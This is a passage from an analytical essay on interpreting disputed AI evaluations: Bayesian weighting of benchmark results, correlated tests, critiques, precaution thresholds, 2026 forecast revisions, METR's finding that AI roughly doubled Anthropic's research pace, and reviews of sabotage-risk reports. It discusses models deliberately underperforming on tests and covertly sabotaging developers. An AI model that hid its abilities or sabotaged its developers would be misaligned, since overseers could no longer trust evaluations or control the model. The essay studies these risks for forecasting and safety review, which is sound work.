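| Fail the model 95% of the time (weak elicitation) | 64% | 11% |
| Pass the model 95% of the time (contamination) | 34% | 3% |

If weak elicitation is the only worry, a pass is almost as informative as on a sound test, because the model succeeded despite the handicap, but a failure is much less informative. Possible contamination instead makes a pass less informative, while a model that fails even though it may have seen the answers probably can't do the task. So a high score on a leaked test is an upper bound on the skill the test was meant to measure, and a low score under weak elicitation is a lower bound.

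A score can be treated as a minimum or maximum only if every serious fault pushes it in the same direction. SWE-bench Verified had faults that pushed scores both ways, so a score of 80% was neither. The number of faulty tasks can still limit the error. The 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty could not, on their own, have moved any score by more than 16.4 percentage points.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to handle because a failure may then be no evidence against the ability. Erik Olsson's rival model allows for a source that is systematically wrong, but Merdes and colleagues warn that a listener's starting beliefs can then determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. Someone convinced that AI models hide their abilities could read every failure as evidence of the ability. Under Bayes' rule, they cannot also treat a pass as evidence of it, because if one result would raise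 the probability, the other must lower it.

### Ten tests that agree

Passing several benchmarks is usually weaker evidence of an ability than passing the same number of independent tests. Benchmarks often share task formats, training data, software and assumptions, so their errors tend to coincide. If ten tests each had a likelihood ratio of 2.8, passing all ten would multiply the odds that a model has the ability by about 30,000 and make it practically certain, but only if the tests were independent.

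Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for J equally accurate sources whose errors all have the same correlation, ρ:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones (10 / 5.5). Adding more sources never brings that total to two, because it stays below 1 / ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The formula is meant for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for pass-or-fail tests. By that guide, 1.8 tests with a likelihood ratio of 2.8 each multiply the odds by about 6.7, which raises a belief of 20% to 63%.

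The same problem affects panels of experts. Broomell and Budescu cite studies in medicine, economics and sport that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.97. For example, the economics experts and the machine learning experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial made almost the same mistake on average. According to earlier work that Broomell and Budescu describe, adding a source that differs from the others can be better than adding the most accurate one. A forecaster who has already seen several coding benchmarks may therefore learn more from a small trial with programmers than from another benchmark.

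In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) measured how much benchmarks overlap. They split the variation in models' scores into separate patterns, then divided 1 by the sum of the squares of each pattern's share of the total. The result would be 1 if there were a single pattern and 6 if there were six equally important ones. It was 1.7 for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, a different model came first 38% of the time.

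In a larger comparison, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that only 12 of 54 benchmarks add independent information. That number is generous, because benchmarks count as independent if the correlation between them is below 0.7.

These studies measure correlations between scores, though, while Clemen and Winkler's formula requires correlations between errors. Readings from two accurate thermometers also agree almost perfectly, because both follow the temperature. Two benchmarks may agree because both measure ability well or because both have the same fault, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. So the overlap shows that extra benchmarks add little new information, but not that the information they share is wrong.

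In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three data points. The formula gives that result if the correlation between their errors is only 0.3.

Forecasters rarely know how correlated different tests of a finding are. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) look for the strategy that does best under the worst possible correlation. When there are two states of the world and two actions, that strategy is to use one source and ignore the rest. This is too cautious for a forecaster who knows something about how the tests were made, but it is a good reason to examine the best test closely before counting how many others agree with it.

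### What a critique is worth

A published critique lowers q, the chance that the test is sound, but critics make mistakes too. Suppose they publish a plausible objection to 80% of unsound tests and 20% of sound ones. An objection then lowers q from 60% to 27%, and the probability that a model that passed the test has the hacking ability falls from 42% to 28%.

Even if the objection were certainly right and the test worthless, belief would only return to 20%. Refuting evidence for an ability is not evidence that the ability is missing, as the dispute over the Erdős problems showed. A critique provides evidence in the other direction only if it includes a better measurement, as when Google repeated Meta's hacking test with proper tools. The new result then replaces the old one, and the forecaster shouldn't count both.

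An objection is much weaker evidence when the critic often objects to sound tests too. If a company objects to 80% of unsound tests and 60% of sound ones whenever a competitor does well, its objection lowers q only from 60% to 53%, and belief from 42% to 38%. These figures apply only until someone checks the objection, as Scale AI's staff did after OpenAI criticised SWE-Bench Pro. When a critique makes several objections, as Lawsen's reply to Apple does, each needs to be judged separately.

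A lack of objections can also be evidence, if critics had a real chance to examine the result. With the same 80% and 20% rates, it raises q from 60% to 86%, and belief after a pass to 57%. For a private benchmark such as FrontierMath, it is very weak evidence.

### Probabilities and precautions

How likely a danger is and what to do about it are separate questions. Suppose missing a real danger is nine times as bad as taking precautions against one that doesn't exist. If p is the probability of danger, doing nothing has an expected loss of 9p, and taking precautions has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so precautions are worthwhile above 10%. This assumes the precautions work completely. If they prevent only half the harm, they are worthwhile above about 18%.

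Many disputes about evaluations don't affect a decision to take precautions when the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 10%. If the model passes the test, the forecaster might put that chance at 69%, 42% or 28%, depending on the quality of the test and its critics, but all three are well above the threshold. The dispute matters more if the model fails. The chance is then 3% if the test was sound, which justifies dropping the precautions, but 11% if weak elicitation may have hidden the capability, which doesn't. When the estimate is this close to the threshold, a further test with better tools is probably worth running.

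People who worry about a danger sometimes raise their estimate of its probability to be on the safe side. This counts the stakes twice, because the threshold for acting should already reflect them. Someone who multiplies the odds by nine out of caution, and then takes precautions above 10%, is taking them whenever their original estimate is above about 1.2%. An inflated estimate also misleads people with different stakes. A company that wants to hire out the same model for routine security checks loses money if the model can't do the work, so it needs the uninflated probability.

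*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a low threshold for taking AI risk seriously, and compares the situation to engineers' warnings to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. One objection is that probabilities of AI disaster are not objective. The paper replies that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a large enough harm justifies action at any probability, anyone could block almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. The paper answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI, but it doesn't settle how improbable a disaster must be before it is reasonable to ignore it.

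### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Some people would discount reassuring results more heavily than alarming ones. Ord and colleagues provide the best argument for this. They write the probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where A means that the argument in a safety report is sound. Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

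The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. If a safety evaluation implies a 0.1% risk, but there is a 10% chance that the evaluation is unsound and a 20% risk if it is, the overall risk is 2.1%. Under the same assumptions, an implied risk of 50% would fall only to 47%. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also works in reverse. With these figures, a 99.9% estimate of disaster should fall to about 92%. Their argument therefore supports heavy discounts for extreme claims in either direction. Reassuring claims about AI warrant larger discounts mainly when they are extreme or when weak elicitation is likely.

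Others would discount both kinds of result equally, which guards against the common bias of checking unwelcome findings closely and letting welcome ones through. A forecaster can reduce this bias by setting q from the test's design before looking at the result. Equal treatment has to mean asking the same questions about both kinds of result, even when the answers justify different discounts. Weak elicitation, for example, should reduce confidence in a failure much more than in a pass, whichever the forecaster was hoping for.

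A third group trusts trends and combined indices more than single scores. METR's trend stayed steep while its figures for individual models kept changing. A fault in one benchmark also has little effect on an average of many. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty.

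In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects that capability has no proper unit. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but ten points on a benchmark may be a small improvement at one point on its scale and a huge one at another. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. In Lewis's view, benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up.

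An index doesn't remove this difficulty, because the distances between models depend on its assumptions. On the curve that Epoch uses, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark can count as one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Another curve would fit the data about as well and space the models differently. Time horizons have a natural unit, so Lizka trusts them more than most benchmarks. Lewis replies that hours of human work don't measure capability. By the figures Lewis uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined.

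Lewis also questions whether two measures that agree are independent. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both rose faster from 2024. Around then, developers released reasoning models and researchers released many new reasoning benchmarks, which separate such models more finely than older benchmarks. METR's task set also changes from very short tasks to longer ones at about the point where its trend steepens. Both accelerations could therefore come partly from the tests. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, because the data would look much the same if progress had really sped up and the index had measured it correctly.

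One reader who replied to *General capability* argued that temperature scales are conventional too, and that engineers manage by building models that predict particular outcomes and constantly checking those models. The reader also recommended asking narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to help a terrorist make a new virus. Another reader saw no conflict between Epoch's straight line and METR's exponential curve, because they express the same progress in different units. Lewis agrees they are essentially the same picture, but takes this as a reason to doubt that either shape is the true one.

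Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by predicting dates and events. If one company's model reaches a score eight months after another's, the lag is eight months however anyone stretches the scale, and Lizka accepts comparisons of this kind. The date when a model first completes a particular task is equally clear. Lewis's objection applies most to claims about the size of a jump or the shape of a curve.

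The remaining view is that real-world outcomes deserve more weight than benchmarks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI does in practice. Benchmarks favour short, precisely specified tasks that a program can grade, and these are also the easiest tasks to train for. Testers also often run benchmarks on small budgets. The paper proposes adding long, messy, real tasks and having people examine a few attempts in detail. In the first experiment it describes, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix.

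One success is good evidence that something is possible, and the researchers told Apple a month before publication that AI-made spam apps might be coming. But one success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed, and because a human made one correction, it doesn't quite show that the agent could do the job alone. Small samples also make it hard to compare models or measure a trend.

Economic figures cover far more cases. Lewis considers them the least bad summary of AI progress, because people care about jobs and income directly. But they respond slowly and depend on much more than ability, including prices, habits and how quickly firms reorganise. Even a trend in a meaningful unit, such as revenue, may not be safe to extend. One reader noted that, at its current growth, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. If forecasters wait for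 outcomes before judging dangerous abilities, the first clear outcome may be the harm that the forecast was supposed to help prevent.

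## How forecasters and safety reviewers have used disputed results

Forecasters publish a date or a number and change it when new results arrive, so anyone can later compare the forecast with the outcome. They seldom write down likelihood ratios. In 2026, several forecasters of AI progress publicly revised their predictions and explained why, and safety reviewers published judgements that relied on many of the same evaluations.

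### Forecasts and outcomes

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (later corrected to 12), and Cotra abandoned the forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a new guess of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

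METR's data could support very different forecasts, depending on which years Cotra extended:

| Past trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026, starting from five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Rule of thumb | Six months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had started from the rule of thumb and added a little in case progress had sped up. Cotra later thought that the trend over the previous year alone would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven years. The mistake was therefore mainly in the choice of trend, not in METR's measurements.

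In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median and far below the revised guess. But they used a new set of harder tasks. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest horizon on those tasks would have been about 2.7 hours a year earlier, half of what METR had measured for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks. If the old tasks do give horizons twice as long, the record on them would have been roughly 50 hours, above Cotra's original range but only half the revised guess.

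The revision relied partly on the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6, which depended more on METR's choice of method than any other model's did. Cotra knew the estimate was noisy and had other evidence too. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra was right to expect faster progress, but may have revised the forecast too much.

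The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also relied heavily on time horizons. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

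Some of that change came from METR's new task set, which had shown a faster trend for mostly the same models, and some came from Kokotajlo's judgement. He lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At the four-month doubling time he now used, models would reach the lower requirement about six months sooner.

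By August, the group thought its method had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, by estimating how quickly the gain above normal speed doubles. With each doubling, a speedup of 1.25 times grows to 1.5, then 2, then 3. The group's dates barely moved, but it felt somewhat more confident in them. Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic badly surprised the group.

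Forecasters have also underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a biology test. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters when AI would match a team of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but a model had reached that level by the time the institute published the forecasts. Their error did not come from a faulty evaluation. The forecasts covered only a written test, however, and answering its questions well is not the same as guiding a novice through laboratory work.

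In all these cases, forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test results would improve. But experts overestimated AI's usefulness in METR's first trial with programmers, predicting a large speedup where METR measured a slowdown. These examples are too few to establish a general error rate, particularly since people are more likely to write about forecasts that missed badly.

None of the forecasters had relied mainly on a finding that critics later overturned. METR revised individual time horizons, but the trend remained steep. The 19% slowdown in METR's trial was easier to misuse. When Anthropic reported that heavy users of its AI felt about twice as productive, a commenter in a LessWrong thread started by wunan replied, "I basically just don't believe it", and cited the trial. The trial gave good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed, but it was weak evidence about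 the effect of newer tools, which METR (2026) thought had probably begun to speed developers up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, trends from earlier years will underestimate future progress. The size of this speedup was in dispute before METR investigated it. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times as fast with AI. In July, Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

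METR published its own assessment on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

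The part METR could publish relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the index rose from October 2025 onward with how quickly it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
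| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection that an index has no natural unit applies here.

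A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the improvement since then. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Unreleased models strengthened the case that the change was lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

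METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, and it said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of the team agreed on a figure of about two. The report therefore gives outside forecasters a benchmark analysis with a wide range of answers, plus the judgement of experts who saw more of the evidence.

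Whether the figure was slightly under or slightly over two mattered for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The threshold applies if automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the company had already exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A measurement with a range of 1.3 to 3 cannot show whether the true figure is above or below two.

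Anthropic's policy avoids part of this problem because the company can also meet the threshold by expecting such progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

### Three responses to one report

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, the member who most strongly expected rapid progress, had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This means AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and have no human researchers than give it up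 and have the best human researchers in the world. All of the update's contributors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

The forecasters checked their forecast against several methods. Simply extending recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched a 1.7-fold speedup, the median moved to February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date was later.

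Selecting runs in this way treats METR's estimate as true. Taken literally, a 4% prior needs a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach even odds, which is a lot to expect from a report with most of its key evidence redacted. Lifland and colleagues had other reasons to believe it, since they already doubted their model and, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was more surprised by other people's surprise than by the report. Ryan Greenblatt, another prominent forecaster, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

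In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold and tried to estimate how much faster its researchers must be working. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted material.

In Cotra's calculation, models improve through more training compute and through better methods, which have the same effect as extra compute. Compute did not speed up, so methods must have improved by more than a factor of two to double the total pace, perhaps by 2.5 to 3. Cotra widened this to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures were uncertain. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour, L, and compute for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery R follows

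R ∝ √(L × C)

Without extra experimental compute, AI would have to multiply labour by four to double R and by nine to triple it. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra raised the estimate to about ten, which would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day.

The squared relationship also magnifies errors. If better methods supplied half of past progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for overall progress becomes a range of about 2.6 to 25 times for labour. There seems to be only weak support for the figure of ten in the speedup of about 12 times that Cotra notes Anthropic staff reported for themselves. That number comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The spring estimate of 1.6 times is also hard to reconcile with ten by October. It covered only engineering, but unless work sped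 up enormously in about seven months, at least one of these figures is probably far off.

Tom Davidson, whose simple model of self-improving AI Lifland and colleagues also used, separated two questions that are easy to run together. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong update towards AI soon automating all AI research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep accelerating until AI reached superintelligence. An explosion requires a feedback loop with three stages:

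- Better models have to supply much more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before.
- More labour has to produce more research, even when compute for experiments is scarce. The recent speedup counts against economists who expected scarce compute to hold back progress immediately, but compute could still become a bottleneck later.
- More research has to produce better models. Davidson thinks this stage is only slightly stronger.

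These three responses all start from the same METR report, so they aren't independent confirmations. Kokotajlo and Lifland also commented on Cotra's post before its publication. If METR's hidden evidence turns out to have another explanation, all three updates will weaken.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, debated Kokotajlo later in November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require serious planning. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would move Erdil from 20% to even odds. Erdil also made predictions that people can check much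 sooner, such as that AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year.

Another doubt is that METR's estimate of about two applies to well-specified tasks, while research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models did poorly on the open-ended tasks in METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, and he called for much more work on them. His point weakens any forecast that extends the estimate to all AI research, though it does not contradict the estimate itself.

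### Safety judgements based on limited ability

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

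This kind of judgement is only as reliable as the capability tests behind it. If reviewers estimate a 5% chance that a model would attempt serious sabotage and, from its test scores, a 1% chance that an attempt would succeed, they put the risk at 0.05%. If the tests were too weak and the true chance of success is 20%, the risk is 1%, or 20 times their estimate, even though the chance of an attempt and the company's safeguards are unchanged.

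Weak elicitation, unfair tests and deliberate underperformance all make a model look less able, and so make this argument look stronger than it is. Anthropic's argument also depends on limited ability, since its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, a possibility that was central to the dispute over emergent abilities.

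A judgement that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also goes out of date quickly. Just over three months passed between 15 July, the date the risk report covers, and the review on 20 October. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would grow by about 80% in that time. Strong safeguards might still work on a better model, but evidence that the old model was too weak to be dangerous would not apply to it.

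In May 2026, METR had already accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions without accepting the company's evidence for it. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) found that the report relied on a staff survey with too few people and coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because its own evaluations had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

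METR's position was reasonable because the claim was modest. Whether Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of five hours or 12 made little difference to whether it could replace a research department. By the summer, the margin was smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both conclusions can be true because a warning threshold is supposed to come well before the danger. But errors that would not have mattered in February could now determine whether Anthropic had to act.

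### Outside access and published reviews

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

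Embedded evaluators can see models and research data long before the public does. In METR's assessment, what might have been a one-off jump looked more convincingly like a change of pace once the internal models were included. But the company still decided which requests to grant and which evidence readers could see. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. Evaluators who depend on a company's continued cooperation may also hesitate to criticise it, although METR's blunt reviews so far show little sign of this.

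Reviewers can do much less without that access, as METR's October review of the risk report shows. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed on its terms before the new arrangement and had only Anthropic's internal report to review. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Published reviews let outsiders see where a company's argument is weak. METR began reviewing Anthropic's safety arguments with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. The May review also has an original and an updated version, so readers can see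 which faults METR found before Anthropic revised its text. However, most of these reviews test an argument that Anthropic chose, largely with data it supplied.

Testers can also report how hard they tried to bring out a model's abilities. AISI, for example, published its hacking results at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, so readers could see how much the lower budget understated what the model could do. If testers list the tools, attempts and budget they used, a safety reviewer can compare the test with the resources an attacker could have. The reviewer still can't tell from this what a better set-up would have achieved, or whether the model was trying.
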